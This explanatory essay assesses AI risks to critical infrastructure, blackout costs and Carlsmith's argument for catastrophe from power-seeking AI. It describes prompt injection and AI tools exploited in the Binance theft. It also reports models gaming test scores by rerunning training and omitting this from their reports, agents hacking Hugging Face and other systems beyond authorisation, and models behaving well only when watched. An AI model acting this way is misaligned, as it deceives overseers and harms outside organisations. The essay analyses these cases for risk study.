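The clearest example of a shared supplier failing is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, which did not involve an opaque model. The security company distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days in many places because staff had to repair computers by hand. The company later traced the crash to a part of its program that needed 21 input values but received only 20 from another part. With an opaque model, the diagnosis might have taken much longer, though a company can return to an older version without knowing what was wrong with the new one.

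In a small example involving AI, the seven Waymo cars all used the same driving system and made the same mistake on May 18. Seven people who had learned to drive separately would be less likely to do that. Opacity can also hide that utilities share a component. Two utilities may buy from competing vendors and believe they have spread their risk, when both vendors adapted the same model. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI investment is concentrated in a handful of private companies, which makes such overlaps more likely.

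### An AI tool turned against its owner

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews*, 2026). They had prepared for months. Binance's account of the attack includes a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's own AI tools (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). The AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its currency (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026). Withdrawals went on for nearly four hours (Radar Digital, *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview*, 2026). The FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor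 for Binance theft*, 2026).

A cryptocurrency exchange is a borderline case of critical infrastructure, but a bank or a power company could install a similar tool. An AI assistant can search files, run programs and connect to other machines for staff, and someone who steals an employee's login can have it do the same things. An attacker may not even need a login, because language models receive their instructions and the documents they work on as one stream of text. A model can therefore follow a command hidden in an email or a web page as if it came from the user, which security researchers call prompt injection.

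In either case, the harmful actions come from a program that the company has authorised. A log can record that the assistant opened a connection to an engineer's laptop at 3 a.m., but if nobody can inspect why, the security team has to guess whether an engineer asked for it. Opacity might therefore delay detection. In the Binance theft, however, the attackers also deceived people and tampered with ordinary software, and limiting what the tool could reach would probably have helped more than explaining its outputs. Although the theft is strong evidence that embedded AI tools can give hackers a way in, it is weak evidence that opacity was the reason.

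### Whether opacity is the real culprit

The flash crash and the CrowdStrike outage did not require an opaque model, and operators can lose their skills to any kind of automation. The Boeing 737 MAX, which Bailey's column mentions, is another case of automation failing without one. The software that pushed the aircraft's nose down before two fatal crashes followed a fairly simple rule and relied on a single sensor. Although Boeing's engineers could have explained the software, it was dangerous because it was badly designed and pilots had not been told it existed.

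One can even argue that a well-tested black box may be safer than a system people understand. The best evidence for this is Waymo's crash record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For serious injuries the reduction is 95%. These are the company's own figures, but it derives them from crash reports that regulators require, and it publishes the data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

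Refusing to use such a system because nobody can explain it could lead to more injuries. *The Black Box Problem* notes that models simple enough for people to follow are often less accurate on images and complex sensor readings. A hypothetical transparent driving system with 2 injury crashes per million miles would be much safer than human drivers, but over the distance Waymo has covered, it would have had about 360 more injury crashes than Waymo's opaque system.

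However, the figures do not quite prove the claim, because they compare an opaque machine with human drivers, who are not transparent either. A driver who brakes too late can give a reason afterwards, but nobody can check whether it was the real one. The figures show that an opaque system can be much safer than what it replaces, but not how it would compare with a good transparent one.

Testing also has trouble with rare conditions. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. The cars' worst problem of the autumn therefore occurred on roads that the impressive figures do not cover. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

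Even a perfect record can't show that a failure is very unlikely unless the record is very long. If a failure has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 3/n per trial. To show with that confidence that a grid model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of blacking out a region, a utility would need about 3,000 years of operation without such a blackout. Ten utilities could pool their records and reach that total in 300 years. But if they all used the same model, a heatwave that made it err could cause failures at all of them in the same week, so their records would not count as ten independent tests. Simulations can cover thousands of years of operation in an afternoon, but they test only the conditions that their designers thought to include.

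How much opacity matters therefore depends on the kind of harm. Car crashes are frequent, mostly separate from each other and limited in size, so a fleet can build up a convincing safety record within a few years. No such record is possible for large blackouts, so understanding the model would matter much more. Waymo could also respond to its freeway problem by keeping its cars off freeways, but a utility can't ask its customers to go without electricity while it retrains its model.

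### What researchers can explain

If engineers could read a model's reasons, they could judge how it would behave in untested conditions. Two common tools offer something like reasons for a single output. LIME makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the output among the inputs, using a method from game theory for sharing a payment fairly among partners.

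A small example shows how SHAP divides credit among a model's inputs. A model forecasts electricity demand of 900 megawatts on an average day. Adding the temperature alone raises the forecast to 1,000, adding the hour alone raises it to 940, and adding both raises it to 1,100. Temperature contributes 100 megawatts if it is added first and 160 if it is added second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 130. The hour gets 70, and the two credits add up to the full increase of 200.

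An operator would learn that temperature mattered most, which could help them catch a broken thermometer. They would not learn whether the model still handles temperature sensibly at 43°C, when it has no data from days above 38°C. *The Black Box Problem* adds that explanations take computing time, can differ between nearly identical cases, and can misrepresent what the model computed. The preprint concludes that current methods are not robust enough to guarantee safety where the stakes are high. They can still help engineers find mistakes during development, when a misleading explanation does little harm.

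Interpretability research has the more ambitious aim of identifying the steps of the computation inside a network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. A model's account of its reasoning can thus be wrong even when its answer is right, so operators have good reason not to accept it as an explanation.

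The same researchers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Methods have since improved, and by late 2026 researchers could say what many individual parts of a language model respond to. They still could not fully explain why a large model produced a particular output, or show from its internals that it would never produce a dangerous one. Most of this research concerns language models, but a model that opens a breaker is more likely to be a smaller network trained on sensor readings. Such networks may be easier to analyse, but researchers have studied them much less.

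## How much damage infrastructure failures do

Nobody has yet traced a large blackout to an opaque AI model, so estimates of the damage have to rely on outages with other causes. The harm from an outage depends mostly on how many people lose power, for how long and in what weather, rather than on its cause, so past outages give a fair idea of how much harm each day without power does. They are a worse guide to how often AI would cause an outage or how far it would spread, because a model shared by many utilities could fail across a wider area than any single storm would reach.

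### Four outages

On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a utility's control computers were failing, and its operators did not realise how weak the network had become. Shortly after 4 p.m. the failure spread across eight American states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), some Americans had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada lost 18.9 million working hours, and its GDP fell by 0.7% that month.

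In February 2021 a freeze disabled nearly half of the generating capacity available to the Texas grid. The operator ordered 20,000 megawatts of rolling blackouts to keep the grid from collapsing, and some people had no power for four days, according to the federal energy regulator's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations* (FERC). S&P Global (2021) counts more than 4.5 million customers without power. A customer is usually a household or a business, so the outages probably affected more than 10 million people. S&P Global puts the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion, while the San Antonio Current puts the storm's damage at $195 billion. Part of any such figure is damage the weather would have caused even with the power on, such as burst pipes and closed roads.

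The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 stopped computers in many industries at once, though the power stayed on. It hit less than 1% of the world's Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and had largely recovered by the next day (TechCentral.ie, 2024, *Microsoft says less than 1% of its systems affected by CrowdStrike failure*), but TechTarget found that other disruption continued into the following week. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. There is no official death count.

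On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity in a cascade that took about 90 seconds. Restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, most of them for around ten hours. The association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026), blamed oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. Spain's main employers' association estimated the cost at €1.6 billion, and the bank RBC at up to €4.5 billion.

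### Official deaths and excess deaths

Officials usually count a death when a certificate or a verified report links it to the event. If the lift in a tower block stops and someone has a heart attack on the stairs, the certificate will probably record only the heart attack. Researchers try to catch such cases by estimating excess deaths. They use data from past years, the season and the temperature to predict how many people would have died anyway, and subtract that from the number who did.

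For the 2003 blackout, counting attributed deaths gives a much lower toll than estimating excess deaths. New York City's health department attributed six deaths to the blackout, most from carbon monoxide, according to Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage*. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated about 90 excess deaths in the city, 12 of them accidental. EBSCO's *Northeastern blackout of 2003* gives only 11 deaths for the whole blackout area.

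The table compares the counts and gives a rough death rate. It leaves out CrowdStrike and adds Puerto Rico, where large areas had no power for months after Hurricane Maria. The population and duration figures are approximate because nobody recorded how long each person went without electricity.

| Outage | Official deaths | Excess deaths | People without power, and average time | Excess deaths per million people per day |
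|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 6 | 90 | 8 million, 1 day | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | 246 | 702 | 11 million, 2 days | 32 |
| Spain, 2025 | 7 | 167 | 45 million, 10 hours | 9 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 64 | 2,975 | 3.3 million, 3 months | 10 |

The Texas estimate, by BuzzFeed News (2021), covers one week and has an uncertainty range of 426 to 978 deaths. Cold explains much of the high rate. Insurance Journal (2022) breaks down the official count by cause: 161 people died of exposure, 25 because an existing illness got worse, for example when dialysis or oxygen stopped, and 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning. Another 22 died on dangerous roads and might have died even without a blackout.

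The Spanish figure is the least certain. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) gives a range of 28 to 300 excess deaths and found no clear excess in Portugal. Over the full week, the Spanish excess is no longer distinguishable from zero, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they would have without the blackout. An earlier paper, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), put the excess at 147 but could not rule out chance, since similar excesses had occurred in previous years without a blackout. In New York, by contrast, Anderson and Bell found that mortality stayed slightly raised for the rest of August, so the blackout had not merely brought deaths forward by a few days.

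The Puerto Rican numbers come from *THE GRAVE YARD DOESN’T LIE* (2021), a reposted BuzzFeed News article that cites a George Washington University study. They include deaths from the hurricane itself and from the damage it did to roads and clinics.

Three of the four rates are so close together partly by luck. Still, a usable rule of thumb is about 10 deaths per million people per day without power in mild or warm weather, and about 30 in severe cold. Applying the lower rate to all 50 million people in the 2003 blackout gives around 500 deaths per day, many times the official total.

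### Why the average misleads

Most blackouts are small and a few are enormous. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, describe the large ones with a formula:

P(S > x) ≈ C × x^(−α)

The probability that a blackout affects more than x customers is roughly Cx^(−α) for large blackouts, where C sets how common they are and α sets how quickly they become rarer as they get bigger. A lower α means more giant blackouts. For American blackouts from 2002 to 2018 that affected more than about 140,000 customers, Nesti and colleagues estimated α at 1.31, with a standard error of 0.08. At that value, a blackout ten times as large is about a twentieth as likely. If sizes followed this formula exactly, the largest 1% of these blackouts would account for about a third of all the customers affected.

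If α is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, and the average computed from real records tends to keep rising as the records cover more years. Actual blackouts have an upper limit because a country has only so many customers, but their average still depends almost entirely on the largest events, which may not have happened yet.

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1:

- *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, from 2005, found an α of 1 for the power lost in North American blackouts.
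- Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, list earlier results from several countries that correspond to values between 0.3 and 1.0. (They quote exponents of 1.3 to 2.0, but for the probability density, which adds 1.)
- Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, found 0.73 to 1.47 for customers' costs at five American utilities.
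- Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, found 0.71 to 1.44 for the minutes of service that customers lost.

Nesti and colleagues argue that values below 1 come from fitting the formula to all outages instead of only the largest. That does not explain Ahmad and Dobson's 2025 results, which use only the largest 5% or 10% of events. A more likely reason for the difference is that Ahmad and Dobson count time without power as well as the number of customers affected. *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process* (2026) found that repair times are also heavy-tailed and grow with the size of the event, so the two effects multiply.

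One of the five utilities had 5,716 outage events in six years. The costliest tenth each cost at least $1.05 per customer served, and the worst cost $5,063. By the 2026 paper's calculations, the utility would need records of about 160,000 large events to estimate their average size with a standard error of 10%. At its current rate, collecting them would take about 1,200 years. The most urban utility would need either 20 years or about 450, depending on which curve one fits to the tail.

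Ahmad and Dobson avoid this problem by averaging the logarithms of the losses, which gives a stable measure for tracking a utility over time. Comparing two threats still requires measuring losses in deaths and dollars, and describing an ordinary bad event and an extreme one separately is safer than quoting an average.

Smaller blackouts can matter as much as giant ones, even when blackout sizes have a heavy tail. If α is exactly 1 and costs are proportional to the number of people affected, blackouts affecting 100,000 to 1 million people contribute the same expected loss as those affecting 1 to 10 million. The 2005 paper concludes that large blackouts carry much more total risk than small ones, but this requires a lower α or costs that rise faster than size.

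### From a costly outage to mass death

At 10 deaths per million people per day, a week-long blackout affecting 50 million people would kill about 3,500. A much higher toll would require a far longer outage or a higher death rate, and the same conditions could produce both.

Longer outages do more damage because people and institutions rely on reserves that run out. Hospital generators need fuel deliveries, and the pumps at filling stations need electricity. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* notes that New York buildings of more than six floors lose their water when the pumps stop. Even with trained staff, Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma had roughly 25% higher mortality over the next week than those that did not, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations Among Florida Nursing Home*.

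Outside help limited every outage described here. Spain restarted its grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco, and Puerto Rico received crews and fuel from the mainland. If neighbouring regions had also lost power, each would have to restart from the few power stations that can start without outside electricity. If staff could not trust the control software, they would also have to run equipment by hand, which they might be unable to do after years of automation. After the four-day outage in Texas, officials said the grid had been minutes from an uncontrolled collapse that could have lasted months.

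Several studies have used scenarios to estimate the damage from longer outages. A 2011 study by the German parliament's technology assessment office assumed that several federal states lost power for at least two weeks. It concluded that medical care and the supply of medicines would largely collapse within a week, even with intensive regional help. *Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, assumed that malware physically damaged 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. In that scenario, 93 million people lose power, some for weeks, and the American economy loses $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version.

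Ahmad and Dobson's 2025 paper treats a month-long total blackout as the costliest possible event. It multiplies 744 hours by an hourly cost of $228 to $370 per customer, which gives $170,000 to $275,000 per customer, or $3.4 trillion to $5.5 trillion for 20 million customers. The method assumes that an hour without power costs as much in the fourth week as on the first day. The figure looks too high because businesses would adapt in some ways, but it also leaves out any breakdown of public order. Ahmad and Dobson offer it only as a rough upper limit.

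The most alarming claim, that an electromagnetic attack on the grid could kill 90% of Americans within a year, has the least evidence to support it. At a congressional hearing in 2008, a member asked whether a novel depicting that death toll was realistic. The chairman of the government's expert commission on such attacks replied that it was in the correct range, and added that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million people. The figure has circulated ever since, but no detailed model supports it.

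### What AI could change

AI could affect how often outages happen, how large they get and how long they last, and it could improve some of these while making others worse.

AI could make large blackouts less frequent. Contact between power lines and trees helped to start several of the large North American blackouts that the Task Force reviewed, and software that finds overgrown branches in aerial photographs could prevent some blackouts of this kind. Better forecasts and earlier warnings of worn equipment would also help. Wrong commands from a model, or attacks that use AI, would make blackouts more frequent. These changes mostly affect C in the formula, and halving C would make large blackouts of every size half as common.

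The size of a blackout depends on how failures spread, and a fast automatic response can contain them. In August 1996 a blackout in the western United States cut off 28,000 megawatts of demand. The Task Force calculated that an automatic safety net, which was out of service, would have kept the loss below 7,200 megawatts. That safety net followed fixed rules, so the case is better evidence for automation in general than for opaque AI. A model shared by many utilities could instead turn separate failures into one larger failure. If that lowered the tail exponent α from 1.31 to 1.1, the smallest blackouts in the tail would be as common as before, but those a hundred times larger would be 2.6 times as likely.

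Researchers disagree about whether anything a utility does can change α. Nesti and colleagues think that the sizes of cities determine α for blackouts, in which case AI could change C but not α. They doubt that upgrading the network would do much about giant blackouts and suggest investing in local generation and storage to help people get through them. Hartmann and colleagues discuss a rival theory, in which grids drift towards a critical point as rising demand uses up spare capacity. If that is right, AI that lets a utility push more power through the same lines could use up the safety margin it was meant to create. The Task Force warned in 2004 that utilities were meeting new demand by loading existing lines more heavily.

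AI could shorten recovery by locating damage and scheduling repair crews, or lengthen it if engineers cannot tell whether a model is safe to switch back on. Software faults can be slow to repair even when people understand them, as happened after the CrowdStrike update. Recovery time directly affects how many people die. If a utility halved the number of blackouts but doubled their length, the death toll would stay the same at a constant daily death rate, and would increase if the rate rose as supplies ran out.

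Utilities will find it easiest to measure how often outages happen, because small ones happen every week, but a few good years would provide almost no evidence about the risk of rare, large blackouts.

### A range for each kind of event

The ordinary range below is based on the outages described above. The extreme range assumes that 50 to 100 million people lose power for one to three months. The lower death toll in that range is calculated from 50 million people, 30 days and 10 deaths per million people per day, and the upper one from 100 million people, 90 days and 30 deaths per million per day.

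| | Ordinary bad event | Extreme event |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 10–50 million | 50–100 million |
| Duration | half a day to four days | one to three months |
| Excess deaths | 100–1,000 | 15,000–270,000 |
| Cost | $2–130 billion | $250 billion to several trillion |

An event can be a catastrophe by its cost but not by its death toll. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold for a catastrophe at $100 billion in costs or one million deaths. The higher estimates of the Texas failure's cost exceed $100 billion, but it killed fewer than 1,000 people.

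The evidence for the extreme event is weak because no industrial country has lost most of its grid for months in peacetime, and the death rates come from outages in which outside help arrived. The toll could be many times the upper figure if water, fuel and medicine all failed across a continent, or below the lower figure if governments rationed fuel and kept water flowing.

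## How superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe

A superintelligent AI system with the wrong goals might resist people's attempts to correct it, whereas equipment broken in a blackout doesn't resist repair, however long the blackout lasts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, drew a similar contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He worried about AI systems that would try to spread and would change their approach when people blocked them.

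The argument that this could end in an existential catastrophe has five premises:

1. Somebody builds AI that outperforms the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. The AI has goals that conflict with those of the people responsible for it.
3. It gains enough power to act on those goals.
4. People fail to correct it in time.
5. The result is permanent.

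Evidence for one premise is not evidence for the others. For instance, a model's proof of a famous theorem supports only the premise about ability.

### Why ability does not guarantee good goals

A very intelligent system can know what people want without wanting it too, so it won't necessarily do what they want. In his orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal.

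Carlsmith illustrates the thesis with a program whose goal is to lose at chess. As the program gets better, it finds cleverer ways to make its opponent win. However skilled it becomes, it never concludes that it should be winning, or reducing poverty, even if it learns exactly what people mean by "good".

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice. A model that learns from human writing may well pick up some human values. The thesis therefore removes one reason to expect good goals, but it does not make bad goals likely.

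### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

Suppose one company tells an AI agent to find a cancer drug and another tells one to increase the profits of a shipping line. Both agents would get further with more money and computing power, and neither could finish if somebody switched it off. Their instructions don't include gaining money or surviving, but both help with almost any large task. This tendency of different goals to favour the same intermediate steps is called instrumental convergence.

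If this argument holds, a system could become dangerous even if its developers never gave it a hostile goal. Many slightly wrong goals would give it a reason to acquire resources and avoid correction, which would bring it into conflict with the people in charge.

The tendency to seek power depends on the kind of system. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has little use for money, while an agent responsible for a company's results over ten years has much more use for it. Carlsmith's claim covers only systems that make plans and understand how power would help them. He adds that such a system might behave well for a long time, because an open attempt to gain power would risk detection. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of good goals, since a system waiting for a chance to gain power would behave the same way.

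### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
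| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The "relevant systems" have to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring power, and they have to plan and understand the value of power. A superintelligent AI would have to outperform people at nearly everything, so the 5% is not strictly an estimate for superintelligent AI. But a system or group of systems that could permanently overpower humanity would probably meet this stricter definition too.

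Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses a similar calculation with four factors, finds no historical precedent or close analogy that could help estimate their values.

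The multiplication is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Becoming certain that permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe would raise the 5.1% estimate only to 5.4%. Becoming certain that safe systems are much harder to build would raise it to about 13%, as would becoming certain that people could not contain the damage.

### How such a product can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make a risk look too small. People seldom give any claim a probability close to 100%, so each extra premise lowers the result. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%, even if the extra four only divide the same scenario into smaller steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy".

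People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. If power-seeking AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, governments have presumably ignored many warnings, so someone who pictures today's governments responding will be too optimistic about the next step. Catastrophe could also happen without every premise being true. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

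The result can also be too high, because a premise may depend on conditions that nobody has listed, such as misaligned systems cooperating instead of getting in each other's way. Carlsmith had broader doubts too, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways their authors never considered, and because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. A three-premise version of his argument also gives about 5%, but it is a weak check because he was already used to the longer version.

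The whole argument might simply be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) shows how to allow for this:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound argument) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety study estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's estimate.

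The correction matters most for claims that the risk is negligible, and is much smaller for an estimate that starts at 5%. If Carlsmith's argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the true risk in that case is 1%, the overall estimate falls to 3.8%. If the true risk is instead 20%, the estimate rises to 9.5%.

### How capable the systems are

In 2026, much of the attention to AI's abilities has focused on whether it can do AI research. If it can, each model would help build the next one faster, and people would have less time to act between the first warning and the arrival of a system too capable to stop.

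In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact share.

Anthropic also told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document contained more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but still thought a factor above two was plausible. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Outsiders cannot check much of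 this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports less dramatic results from a test by the research group Epoch AI. The group asked two models to invent a better way of training AI, giving each 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no improvement. On a more generous reading, Sol's score was 35%, but its method made training much slower.

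Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match its results, so a shortage of ideas was not the only obstacle. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reported a similar failure in July. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

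Anthropic's figure is compatible with these tests because much research consists of well-defined tasks, such as writing code and running planned experiments, and a model can lead many of those before it can invent a method. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that models can also reach major new results, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check every step. Ideas about training AI are harder to evaluate quickly.

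Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" despite the low scores. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that models' AI research abilities are also getting harder to measure, so better measurements may not come soon.

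Carlsmith's estimates of 65% for building the relevant systems by 2070 and 80% for strong incentives to do so now look low, because AI companies already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. If both premises were certain and his other four probabilities stayed the same, the product of all six would rise from about 5% to about 10%. But what people have learned since 2021 about goals and correction could raise or lower those four.

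### How well training controls goals

Developers try to give a model good goals by training it on examples of good behaviour, but they cannot train it on every situation it will meet. Waymo's cars have the same problem in unfamiliar roadworks.

Results from 2026 are mixed on whether good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older versions of Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test made up of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved scores, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits, so a model may score well only because it has learned the test. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026),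 Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A superintelligent system could make this worse by recognising tests. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument as claims researchers can check, lists "situational awareness" as a precondition. A system with this ability knows it is an AI and can tell whether it is in training or in use, so it could behave well only when watched. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

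The Epoch AI test produced a small example of a model pursuing something other than what its users wanted. Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

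These findings are good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably control what a model aims at. They are much weaker evidence that a model would pursue a lasting misaligned goal across many situations, which the catastrophe argument depends on. A model that behaves inconsistently might be unable to carry out a long plan against anyone.

### Whether a system could gain power

Carlsmith expects a misaligned system to gain power by ordinary means, such as money, hacking and persuasion. Copies of the system could share information and coordinate better than any human organisation. Routes that depend on new weapons or factories would be slow, because they require laboratories, workers and physical experiments. A system that provided useful services might not need violence, at least until people tried to stop it.

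In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

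This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents' goal was to do well in a test, and access to another company's computers was a step towards that. The episode also shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate without their developers arranging it, which makes Carlsmith's point about copies less speculative. But the agents' task already involved hacking, and their goal was narrow and short-term. Nothing METR reported suggests that they sought lasting control. The damage was also far below Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

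Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. If a model believes its target is imaginary, a break-in is weak evidence about its goals. The cases are stronger evidence of a failure by the testers, who relied on a simple barrier and did not notice that it was missing. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

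### Whether people would correct it

Carlsmith doesn't think power-seeking AI would necessarily succeed. He expects smaller failures to come first and provoke product recalls, new laws and changes in how companies work. He points out that nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans.

Some correction of this kind happened in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. She explains that this is not very reassuring because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

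Even if people took the warnings seriously, they could still fail to correct the problems. If AI research speeds up enough, a dangerous system might arrive before anyone has learned from its weaker predecessors. If safe systems cost more or perform worse, cautious companies might lose business to reckless ones. And if a system hides its goals well, there may be no warning.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is among the most detailed attempts to show that existing models pose little danger. One possibility it considers is severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across most situations. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely, but that if it did exist, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A summary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its overall rating of the misalignment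 risk from "very low" to "low".

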